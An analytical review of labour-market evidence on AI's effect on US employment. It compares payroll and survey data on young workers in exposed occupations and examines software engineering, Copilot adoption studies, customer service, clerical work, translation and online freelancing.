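Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. A general slump in office work is a weaker explanation for it, because such a slump would not obviously follow how people use Claude. But automating and complementary uses are hard to separate, and people may automate most in occupations whose routine work employers were already cutting back. Meng and Chen find a difference in the same direction in the CPS, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero and is sensitive to earlier trends.

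The age pattern may arise because AI is better at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. A new accountant knows the rules, while an experienced one also knows which client's figures need a second look. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an OpenAI model score about 7,500 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much the work relies on each kind of knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers loses statistical significance once the researchers account for the share of workers with degrees, so the test cannot distinguish an effect of AI on codified knowledge from some other problem in the market for graduates.

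### What other national data show

Meng and Chen use two public sources, the QWI and the CPS, to check whether the pattern appears outside ADP's client firms. They take the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, subtract the change in other jobs, and then subtract the same difference for older workers. This removes the effect of anything that affects exposed jobs equally at all ages. The QWI figures below come from 21 states with long records and compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. The CPS figures compare ages 22 to 25 with ages 30 to 49.

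| Change in employment, log points | QWI, exposed industries, to late 2025 | CPS, exposed occupations, July 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed jobs | −14.3 | +0.2 |
| Young workers, other jobs | +8.2 | +7.9 |
| Older workers, exposed jobs | +2.3 | +8.6 |
| Older workers, other jobs | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| Relative change for young workers in exposed jobs | −17.8 | −12.7 |

The QWI and CPS give similar overall results for different reasons. Young employment in exposed industries fell substantially in the QWI, while young employment in exposed occupations hardly changed in the CPS. The decline in the CPS was relative, because young employment grew elsewhere and older employment grew faster in exposed occupations than in others. The CPS and ADP data differ on whether these occupations employed fewer young people than in 2022.

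The sources agree more closely on age, with both showing the largest relative decline among the youngest workers. In the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the decline is about 15 log points at ages 22 to 24 and only 3 at ages 25 to 34. In the Current Population Survey, it is about 13 points at ages 22 to 25, 8 at ages 26 to 29 and close to zero at ages 30 to 34.

The CPS gap is also recent. From November 2022 to June 2025, Meng and Chen find a relative decline of 1.8 log points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the survey could reliably detect only declines of about 11 points or more over that period. The later decline is statistically significant when exposure is measured with the GPT-4 score, but it is 7.6 points and not significant with Anthropic's observed exposure measure.

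The CPS result depends even more on whether one measures the change in total employment or the average change across occupations. Suppose one occupation loses 200 of its 1,000 young workers, while nine others with 100 young workers each lose none. Total employment falls from 1,900 to 1,700, or by about 11%. But the average decline across the ten occupations is only 2%, because each occupation counts equally regardless of how many workers it has.

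The 12.7-point decline comes from national totals. When Meng and Chen give equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month, the CPS decline shrinks to 2.0 points and is indistinguishable from zero. Many of these combinations contain very few young respondents, and those with none drop out, so noise may explain part of the difference. The QWI result holds up much better. The national decline is 16.2 points when each combination of industry, state and quarter counts equally. On this evidence, the QWI supports the payroll finding much more strongly than the CPS does.

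But the gap in the QWI may partly reflect the fortunes of whole sectors. Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure labels 999 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the real one. A gap that large almost never appeared when they shuffled the labels among all industries, but it appeared about 12% of the time when they shuffled them only within broad sectors, which is above the usual 5% threshold. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether young workers lost ground because their particular industry was exposed or because young workers were doing badly across their sector.

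### The gap that a larger survey does not show

The most serious challenge to the size of the payroll finding comes from the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly Census Bureau household survey that records age and occupation and has a much larger sample than the CPS. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it to compare employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024. Growth was about 2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth in the ACS, compared with 13 points lower in the ADP sample.

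Sampling error in the ACS cannot explain the difference between the ACS and ADP estimates. The ACS 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, and even 5.5 points is less than half the ADP figure. Restricting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, leaves the ACS gap at about 2 points.

The disagreement is much larger in some sectors than in others.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS | Share of young workers, ADP | Exposure gap, ACS (points) | Exposure gap, ADP (points) |
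|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods production | 20% | 23% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The two sources nearly match in professional, information and financial services, where many of the most exposed office jobs are. These services employ a third of the young workers in the ADP sample but just over a fifth of those in the ACS, so they count for more in the ADP total. In education, health and public administration, the sources differ even in direction, with the ACS showing employment of young workers rising by 13% in the most exposed occupations and falling by 12% in the least exposed.

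Some of this may come from a change in the ACS. In 2024 the Census Bureau substantially revised its estimates of immigration, which changed the number of people each respondent represents. It advises users to compare percentages and averages across years, where possible, instead of totals. Employment growth is a change in totals, so the revision can distort it.

As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weighting them. This raised the gap among full-time employees from about 2 points to 4 and cut the positive gap in education, health and public administration by more than half. The two sources still differ by about 9 points.

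The remaining difference could mean that jobs moved between firms. If established ADP clients hired fewer young accountants while newer or smaller firms hired more, the ADP sample would show a decline that did not occur nationwide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against applying their 19% to the whole economy. The evidence most strongly supports the narrower claim that young workers in the most exposed occupations in professional, information and financial services had fallen far behind by 2024.

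The ACS comparison ends before much of the change in the other sources occurred. The comparable ADP gap has since widened from 13 points to about 20, and the CPS gap appears only from July 2025. The mismatch up to 2024 is a reason to doubt the size of the national effect, but the effect could have grown since.

### The latest readings

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish a monthly dashboard based on the same kind of payroll data. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a sample of 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. The sample covers a five-year window that moves forward each month, so the set of firms can change slightly between releases.

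The first release showed that employment at ages 22 to 25 had fallen by 3.8% a year since November 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Over the 41 months to April 2026, a yearly fall of 3.8% adds up to about 12%, in line with the study's figure for the most exposed fifth. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

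The page that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated on October 21, 2026 gives growth rates for women and men separately.

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Yearly growth since November 2022 | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

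Young women's employment has done worse than young men's at every level of exposure. Women are also more likely to work in exposed occupations, with 44% in the most exposed fifth compared with 32% of men. The lab concludes that this difference in occupations explains most of the AI-related gap between the sexes.

Employment in the most exposed jobs fell faster over the past year than its average since 2022, for both women and men. But the least exposed jobs weakened too, and the gap between the two groups narrowed. For women it was 1.8 points over the past year, compared with an average of 5.8 points a year since 2022, and for men it was 4.2 points, compared with 5.2. Exposure to AI is a poor explanation for falling employment in the least exposed jobs, so something else is probably also holding back young women's employment. However, the least exposed fifth of occupations has only 6.4% of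 the sample's workers of all ages, so a single year's change among its young women could easily reverse.

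## Software engineering

If AI has reduced employment anywhere, the effect should appear first in software engineering, because programmers and developers rank near the top both in how much of their work AI could do and in how much people use AI for that work. Most of the usual indicators are compatible, though they seem to conflict because they cover different workers or count job advertisements instead of people. The number of computer programmers is falling, but the country has more software developers relative to its population than in 2021. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 dropped by about a fifth after late 2022. By mid-2026, employers were advertising almost 15% more software jobs than in early 2025.

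### Programmers and developers

Official statistics divide the people who write software into several occupations. Computer programmers mainly write and test code, often to someone else's specification. Software developers also design applications and work out what users need. The two occupations overlap considerably. Crane and Soto concluded from developers' survey descriptions of their own duties that developers do a great deal of coding, although O\*NET's task list suggests they do little.

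American employers had 92,230 programmers and 1,687,890 developers in May 2025, according to OEWS figures reproduced in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). A year earlier they had 109,870 programmers, according to *Computer Programmers salary*, a web page that republishes the same survey's results. The number of programmers thus fell 16% in one year, and the true fall may be steeper because OEWS pools three years of responses.

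The headlines about vanishing programmers are about a small occupation. Developers outnumber programmers by about 18 to 1, and the 17,640 programming jobs lost that year equal about 1% of developer employment. If some employers changed their programmers' job title to developer, the statistics would show fewer programmers even though those workers had kept their jobs.

Programmer employment began falling long before generative AI. The number of full-time programmers in the Current Population Survey fell 39% between 2000 and 2022, from 689,000 to 422,000, according to the series *Employed full time* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. It then fell to 325,000 in 2024 before rising to 352,000 in 2025. The size of the recent decline depends on the starting year, because the 2025 figure is 17% lower than in 2022 but only 9% lower than in 2021.

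In the latest data, the number of programmers rose 8% in the CPS but fell 16% in OEWS. The CPS total is also almost four times the OEWS total. A likely reason is that people describe their own jobs in the CPS, while employers classify them in OEWS, and many who call themselves programmers may be classified as developers by their employers. Neither series is a good measure of demand for people who write code.

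The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of programmers will fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, a much smaller drop than its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey shows for a single year. The bureau still expects about 5,500 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation.

Developers have fared better. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that they made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021. That is good evidence against a collapse in developer employment, but comparing only those two years can't show whether growth stalled after ChatGPT's release, because strong growth in 2022 could outweigh three weak years afterward.

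### How much growth slowed after ChatGPT

To avoid relying on job titles, Crane and Soto group occupations by how much programming they require. O\*NET rates the importance of programming skill from 1 to 5 for about 900 occupations, and Crane and Soto estimated the missing ratings from task descriptions. They call an occupation a coding occupation if it scores at least 2.76, which just excludes managers of computer systems. The ten CPS occupations that qualify accounted for 3.7% of American employment, or about 5.7 million jobs, in November 2022.

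Developers make up 37% of this group, computer scientists and web developers another third, and programmers only 8%. The rest include network administrators, database administrators and physicists. Including developers was a judgement call, because O\*NET has no programming score for them and their estimated score was low. Leaving them out does not change the main result.

Crane and Soto take coders' share of employment from the CPS each month and apply it to total employment in the larger employer survey. Using CPS counts directly would make many occupations appear to slow down, because the CPS total has grown more slowly than the employer total since the pandemic. They then compare the yearly growth of coder employment before and after November 2022, using about eleven years of data.

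| Where coders work | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Slowdown (points) | Slowdown after industry control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industries with at least 10% coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Coder employment had been growing almost four times as fast as private employment overall, but its growth slowed to about 1% a year. Growth stopped in the industries that depend most on coders, which employ nearly half of them.

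The last column of the table accounts for changes in the industries that employ coders. About a third of coders work for firms that design and run computer systems for other businesses. If those firms did badly for a few years, coder employment would have suffered even if AI had no effect on it. Crane and Soto therefore estimate how many coders there would have been if coder jobs had changed only in line with the industries they are in.

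Suppose a country has 1,000 coders, 600 in software consultancies and 400 in banks. Over a year, consultancies cut their other staff by 5% and banks increase theirs by 2%. The calculation has three steps.

1. Weight each industry's growth by its share of coders: 0.6 × (−5%) + 0.4 × 2% = −2.2%.
2. Apply the result to the number of coders, which gives a prediction of 978.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual number. If only 940 coders remain, 22 of the 60 lost jobs reflect the industries' fortunes, and the other 38 reflect something specific to coders.

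Crane and Soto repeat this calculation for each month using real industries, link the monthly predictions into one series, and set the series to equal actual coder employment in November 2022. They exclude coders from each industry's growth because a fall in coding jobs would otherwise lower the prediction too. Finally, they test whether the gap between actual and predicted employment changed at a different rate after ChatGPT's release.

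After controlling for industry conditions, growth in coding jobs still slowed by 3.2 points a year, so those conditions explain only a small part of the 3.9-point slowdown. In industries with few coders, the estimated slowdown is larger with this control, because other employment there held up better than coding jobs did. As a check, Crane and Soto ran the same test on the 20% of jobs least exposed to AI and found no significant change in their main estimate.

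The method works only if an industry in trouble normally cuts coders in the same proportion as everyone else. A bank that needs to save money might instead postpone new software and keep its branch staff. Crane and Soto would then count an ordinary cost cut as a shock to coders. The control also can't remove other shocks specific to coders, such as a 2022 change in the tax treatment of software research costs.

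The paper's figures suggest another reason for caution. In the employer survey, employment in industries with many coders grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and shrank by 1.0% a year after ChatGPT's release, a slowdown of almost 5 percentage points. The prediction based on the CPS for a similar set of industries slows by only about 2.7 points. Part of the difference arises because the employer figures include coders and the prediction excludes them. But if the CPS misses part of the slump in these industries, the control removes too little of the industry-wide slowdown, and the slowdown specific to coders is smaller than 3.2 points.

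The result also depends on which occupations count as coding. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

### The missing half-million jobs

Crane and Soto use the control to estimate roughly how many more jobs would have existed without AI. If AI lowered growth by 3% a year, then after three years employment is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, of what it would have been. The missing 9% of 5.7 million jobs is about 500,000.

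The 500,000 jobs in Crane and Soto's estimate were never created. Growth of 1% a year implies that the number of coders rose by roughly 170,000 over the same three years. Crane and Soto say they do not read their result as evidence that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many would-be coders found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding. The calculation also ignores any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making businesses more productive, and it assumes that AI caused the whole slowdown specific to coders.

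The comparison also assumes that the earlier growth could have continued. Crane and Soto defend this by noting that coder employment in late 2022 was back on its pre-pandemic trend, so they are not comparing the later years with an unusual peak. Even so, 4.9% a year is a high rate to sustain, since it would double employment in about 14 years.

The timing fits AI only loosely. The gap between actual and predicted employment widens markedly in mid-2024, when models had become much better at programming. But a statistical test for changes in the trend identifies one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that this date reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI, but say their samples are too noisy to settle it. They also point out that employers may have stopped hiring before AI made anyone more productive, because they expected it to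 replace coders.

### Developers in their early twenties

The slowdown has affected the youngest developers most. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* that by July 2025 employment of developers aged 22 to 25 in ADP's payroll records was 20% below its late-2022 peak. Employment was mostly flat among developers aged 26 to 30 and had grown in every older group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a 20% fall for the youngest developers in data through September 2025.

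Some press reports make this decline look much more abrupt. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) dates the fall of nearly 20% from 2024, but the payroll researchers measure it from late 2022.

The weakness may since have spread to slightly older developers. The July 2026 update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in older groups. The dashboard does not cover exactly the same firms as the earlier data, so the comparison is approximate.

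A general shortage of jobs for young people would produce this pattern in other occupations too. Among stock clerks, who have low exposure to AI, the dashboard shows little relationship between age and employment growth. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers. But the dashboard leaves out start-ups, so it overstates the decline in software if more young developers now join them.

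The CPS is too small to check the figure. If one developer in ten is aged 22 to 25, a typical month's survey would include only about 70 developers in that age group.

### Job postings since the 2022 peak

Technology job postings more than doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, according to Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025). By July 2025 they were 36% below their pre-pandemic level. Software development postings fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023.

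Software job postings have since partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, reports that American software postings rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings went from about 37% below their February 2020 level to 27.5% below it, recovering about a quarter of the decline since the pandemic began.

The lab measures the rebound from the launch of Claude Code and calls the timing a coincidence that "cannot be ignored", though it also warns that correlation does not imply causation. The timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rebound, because few employers could have changed their hiring plans within weeks of one product's release. Software also had more room to recover than most occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, and in the last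 of those four years they generally rebounded most in the same occupations. AI could have raised demand for this work, but a partial recovery from an unusually deep slump would produce much the same pattern.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. The recovery may have left beginners out, but the 71% share isn't enough to establish this, because Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) also reports that software postings are overwhelmingly senior to begin with. If senior roles were already 80% of postings, for example, a 71% share of the growth would mean that other roles had grown faster than senior ones.

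Earlier figures are better evidence of a shift towards experienced workers. In early 2025, postings for senior and managerial technology jobs were 19% below their pre-pandemic level, while those for standard and junior jobs were 34% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025). The share of technology postings that asked for at least five years' experience rose from 37% to 42% between the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, as the share asking for two to four years fell. The change therefore also hurt people who already had a few years' experience.

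Employers increasingly want familiarity with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 47% of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI in April 2026. Many of these postings may be for ordinary development jobs where employers expect developers to use AI tools.

### Demand levels off in late 2026

More recent figures suggest that the recovery has slowed, at least at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses data on openings at more than 9,000 of these companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew by 29% during 2024 and 15% during 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March.

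This could be consistent with Indeed's figures, which cover all types of US employers through mid-2026. More than half of the coders in Crane and Soto's group work outside the industries that depend most on them, so banks, hospitals and manufacturers could still be advertising for developers after technology companies have stopped adding openings.

Hiring looks much weaker than advertising. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number has fallen every year since 2022. From January 2024, engineering openings rose by 44% while hires fell by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find, but companies may instead be leaving advertisements up without much intention of filling the posts. Some of the divergence could also come from jobs in other countries, because the figure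 for openings is global while the figure for hires covers only the United States.

Rachitsky sees a hopeful sign for engineers in the rise of nearly 300% in openings for technology recruiters since mid-2023. Companies usually need recruiters before they expand, but the people they hire may not be engineers. Openings for product managers, who decide what software a company should build, have grown faster than openings for engineers since the start of 2023.

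### Do companies that buy Copilot hire more beginners?

Unlike the payroll data, one study of individual companies links AI to more hiring of software engineers. *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) matched hiring records with licences for Copilot, the AI coding assistant that GitHub sells. The researchers work at GitHub and LinkedIn, both owned by Microsoft. They found that firms with Copilot were about 3 to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they hired more people at entry level. A firm with a 20% chance of making such a hire would see it rise to about 21%. New hires listed about 5% more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills.

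*How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Probabl's interview with Carpanelli, says the study covers tens of thousands of companies over six years. The researchers read the result as a sign that higher productivity and new tasks have outweighed any displacement of engineers. But companies choose whether to buy Copilot, and a company that is expanding its engineering team has more reason to buy tools for it and would have hired more beginners anyway.

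Raymond and Dillon found that companies that bought Copilot were already adding software engineers faster than other companies before they bought it. They followed 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub Enterprise, a system for managing code that does not itself involve AI. Between 2021 and 2022, software engineering staff grew by 15.6% at the companies that later bought Copilot, compared with 10.3% at those that had not bought it by June 2025. A simple before-and-after comparison, allowing for conditions common to all firms, links Copilot to 1.8% more software engineers, but that increase may reflect growth that was already under way.

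Raymond and Dillon separate Copilot's effect from that growth by using the dates when companies were due to review their GitHub contracts. Companies had fixed these dates before Copilot for Enterprise went on sale in January 2023, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell them Copilot. A company with an early review date was therefore likely to get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. A review raised the share of companies that had Copilot a year later by 19 percentage points.

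It also lowered hiring for technical jobs by about 8%. If that whole drop came from the roughly one company in five that bought Copilot because of the review, technical hiring at those companies fell by about 36%. The estimated fall for junior software engineers is about 45%. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures, or in hiring for jobs maintaining systems and networks, which involve less coding.

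These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the decline in hiring runs from 3% to 65% for all technical roles and from 1% to 85% for junior engineers, so the data fit anything from a negligible effect to a near-halt in junior hiring. The estimates apply only to large companies that bought Copilot because of a contract review. A review might also prompt managers to look for savings elsewhere, including in staff, though hiring of accountants and financial analysts showed no such effect. After a year, total technical employment had not measurably changed.

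Raymond and Dillon's design is nevertheless better suited to measuring Copilot's effect on hiring, because it does not depend on which companies wanted the product. Their results weaken the case that the association Baird and colleagues found is an effect of AI, but do not rule it out, since smaller companies may respond differently. The results also do not settle the effect of today's tools. Raymond and Dillon describe them as early effects from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were common. By October 2026, agents were involved in a third of the code changes that developers proposed on GitHub, up from less than a tenth a year earlier, Tech Times UK reported.

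### Fewer computer science students

Enrolment in computer science has fallen, apparently because students are responding to the weaker job market. This cannot explain why fewer young developers were employed in 2025, because people aged 22 to 25 that year would typically have started their degrees between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Students choosing other subjects today will not reduce the number of new computer science graduates until around 2030.

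When fewer newly trained developers enter the job market, the payroll figures will become harder to interpret. Employment of young developers could then keep falling even if employers want to hire more of them. Starting pay and the time it takes to fill a post would help to distinguish a shortage of graduates, which should raise both, from a shortage of jobs, which should lower both.

### Which figures fit together

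Employment in the whole occupation can grow slowly while employment among its youngest workers falls steeply. Suppose 10 out of 100 developers are aged 22 to 25. If that group shrinks by 20%, 8 remain, and if the number of older developers rises from 90 to 93, the total is 101. The payroll records, Crane and Soto's growth rates and the tougher experience requirements in job advertisements are all consistent with the number of coders still growing each year while employers hire fewer beginners.

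The fall in hiring is also consistent with growing employment, provided that fewer engineers are leaving their jobs. A company with 100 engineers that loses 15 a year must hire 16 to grow by 1%. If only 7 leave, it needs to hire just 8. The company grows at the same rate, but has half as many openings for newcomers.

The hardest conflict to resolve is over the number of developers. Richardson writes that ADP's researchers found the country employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Crane and Soto's growth rate implies that the number of coders rose by about a quarter between the start of 2018 and late 2022 alone. Their group is broader than developers, but the gap seems too large for a difference in definition to explain. Developers may have moved to employers that do not use ADP. If so, ADP's records exaggerate the occupation's weakness, and perhaps also the job losses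 among its youngest workers.

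## Customer service, office support, translation and other exposed work

Outside software, the clearest job losses since ChatGPT's release are in customer service. Clerical and sales jobs also shrank, but mostly before 2023. Translators began losing work to Google Translate in the 2010s. For writers and designers, many of whom freelance, the best evidence comes from websites where clients hire people by the task. Most of these sources cover workers of all ages, so they can't show whether beginners have fared worse than others, as beginners in software have.

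### The government's list of 18 occupations

In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations in which it expected AI to affect employment, which it described as examples rather than a definitive list. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* lists all 18: customer service representatives, four kinds of secretary, five sales jobs, two kinds of clerk, paralegals, technical writers, interpreters and translators, graphic designers, broadcast announcers and models. None of them is a software job, so the list gives a picture of exposed work outside software.

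These occupations have about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, which uses the Bureau's OEWS employer survey. The table's relative shortfalls compare each group with total employment.

| Group | Change in jobs | Change | Relative shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
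| All 18 occupations | About −20,000 | −0.2% | 1.0% |
| The 17 other than medical secretaries | About −144,000 | −1.6% | 2.4% |
| Customer service representatives | −130,180 | −4.8% | 5.6% |
| Secretaries, except medical, legal and executive | −31,030 | −1.8% | 2.6% |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, except technical | −28,670 | −2.3% | 3.1% |

Growth in medical secretary jobs, driven by the expansion of health care, offset much of the fall in the other 17 occupations. If medical secretaries held a tenth of the group's 10 million jobs, the other occupations lost 1.6% of 9 million jobs, or about 144,000. The whole group lost only about 20,000, so medical secretaries would have gained about 124,000.

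Leaving out medical secretaries shows what happened to the other jobs, but it also makes the list look like a better predictor of job losses than it was. The Bureau expected AI to affect medical secretaries too, yet their employment grew, evidently because growing demand for health care outweighed whatever work AI saved.

Customer service accounts for most of the remaining loss. On the same assumption, the 16 occupations other than medical secretaries and customer service representatives lost only about 14,000 of their 6.3 million jobs. Some of them must have grown, since ordinary secretaries and wholesale sales representatives alone lost about 60,000. The list therefore doesn't show a general decline in exposed office work that year.

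Employment in the 17 occupations also fell by 1.6% in the previous year, but two falls in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. OEWS pools responses across years, so consecutive annual estimates share two-thirds of their responses, and a single sharp fall would appear as smaller falls over several years.

The largest percentage declines in employment since May 2022 were among credit authorizers, checkers and clerks (26.2%), broadcast announcers (20.8%) and sales engineers (13.2%), the Daily Herald reports. All three are small occupations. Lenders were using automated credit scores decades before ChatGPT, so generative AI is only one possible cause of the decline in credit clerks.

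In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a broader classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combines five existing measures of exposure, including those of Eloundou and colleagues and of Massenkoff and McCrory, to sort 831 occupations into four groups.

### Customer service

Customer service is one of the ten largest occupations in the country, with about 2.6 million employees in May 2025. Exposed workers tend to be well paid, but customer service representatives earned an average of $46,590 a year, compared with $69,770 for all employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). They typically need only a high school diploma.

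The household survey suggests that the decline began after ChatGPT's release. The totals below add FRED's separate yearly series for women and men who work full time as customer service representatives.

| Year | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,219,000 | 645,000 | 1,864,000 |
| 2022 | 1,357,000 | 739,000 | 2,096,000 |
| 2023 | 1,426,000 | 731,000 | 2,157,000 |
| 2024 | 1,284,000 | 651,000 | 1,935,000 |
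| 2025 | 1,244,000 | 683,000 | 1,927,000 |

Total employment fell by 11% between 2023 and 2025, with nearly all of the drop in 2024. This timing fits AI as a cause better than a decline beginning in late 2022 would. But employment in 2025 was still 3% higher than in 2021, when the country was recovering from the pandemic, so some of the fall may have reversed a hiring surge.

Full-time employment barely changed between 2024 and 2025 in the household survey, but the employer survey shows a 4.8% fall in the year to May 2025. The difference could arise because the employer survey pools data from earlier periods. If so, its latest figure reflects a drop that happened mostly in 2024, rather than continuing job losses.

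The BLS projects that customer service employment will fall by only 5% from 2025 to 2035. It still expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. Employers could therefore cut 130,000 jobs in a year without dismissing anyone, by leaving fewer than half of those openings unfilled.

AI might reduce the need for customer service representatives, according to a document hosted by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body. Chatbots can sort customers' problems by topic and difficulty so that representatives deal only with the harder ones, which lets fewer representatives serve a growing number of customers. In the document's forecast, AI limits demand for human representatives but doesn't end it.

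### Clerical and sales work

Clerical work has a much longer history of decline. In EPI's comparison of yearly averages from the household survey, employment in office and administrative support was 7.2% lower in the year to March 2026 than in 2019, but 2.9% higher than in the year to March 2023, which implies that it fell by almost 10% before growing again. Sales employment also fell by almost 10% between 2019 and 2023, but then by only another 0.4%.

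Only four months of the year to March 2023 came after ChatGPT's release, so generative AI cannot explain the earlier losses. It could still have slowed the recovery in office support. These broad groups might also mask losses, as medical secretaries do on the Bureau's list, so the number of ordinary secretaries could fall while clerical work as a whole grew.

Older office technology is a more plausible cause of the long decline. The National Academies document lists automated phone systems, which long predate chatbots, among the reasons to expect fewer non-medical secretaries. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover after any of them (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

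The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose another 761,900 jobs, or 3.9%, between 2024 and 2034, and sales to lose 297,800, or 2.0%. Employers were going to cut many clerical jobs even without generative AI, so a study can't attribute every loss to it. To isolate AI's effect, a study would have to show that the decline had sped up, and EPI's figures do not show that.

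### Translation

Translators faced competition from machine translation before other exposed workers faced it from newer AI tools. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more, by about 0.7 percentage points for each additional percentage point of use. They estimate that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more new translator jobs in the country.

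These jobs were never created, like the missing coding jobs in Crane and Soto's estimate. Places where people search for translations may also differ from other places in their industries or immigration, so the result depends on how well the study accounts for these differences. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, so a decline in translation since 2022 continues an older one.

AI's effect also depends on which part of the job it takes over. In the Goldman Sachs podcast interview *How will AI impact the labor market*, Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compares proofreaders with taxi drivers. Spell-checkers took over the least skilled part of proofreading, so there were fewer proofreaders, but they earned more. Satellite navigation took over the most skilled part of taxi driving, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job and pay fell.

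The effect on translators depends on which work AI takes over. If it handles simple texts and leaves contracts and novels to people, translators will resemble proofreaders. If it produces good drafts of everything, and people with weaker language skills can check them, translators will resemble taxi drivers. Their pay might then fall while their number held up, so employment figures alone could fail to show the damage.

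### Freelance work sold online

A shop that pays a freelancer to write ten product descriptions a month can stop as soon as the current batch is finished, without owing notice or severance pay. Demand for freelancers can therefore respond to a new tool within months. Online platforms record each job advertised and each contract signed, so their data cover some of the self-employed workers whom OEWS excludes.

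Three studies use platform records from around the time of ChatGPT's release. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers on Upwork, a large international platform, and used a difference-in-differences design to compare those in writing-related occupations with those whose work ChatGPT affected less. Relative to the comparison group, the writing group's monthly contracts fell by about 2% after the release, and its monthly earnings by about 5%.

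Hui and colleagues found that a good record on the platform did not protect freelancers, and they found some evidence that the most successful ones lost more than others. In ADP's payroll records, by contrast, experienced employees have done better than beginners. One possible reason for the difference is that an experienced employee knows the firm and its customers, while a client may hire even an excellent freelancer for just one piece of text.

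*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for work that depends more on manual skills, using data from a leading platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. Posts for creating images fell by 17% after AI image generators appeared, which is some of the most direct evidence on graphic design.

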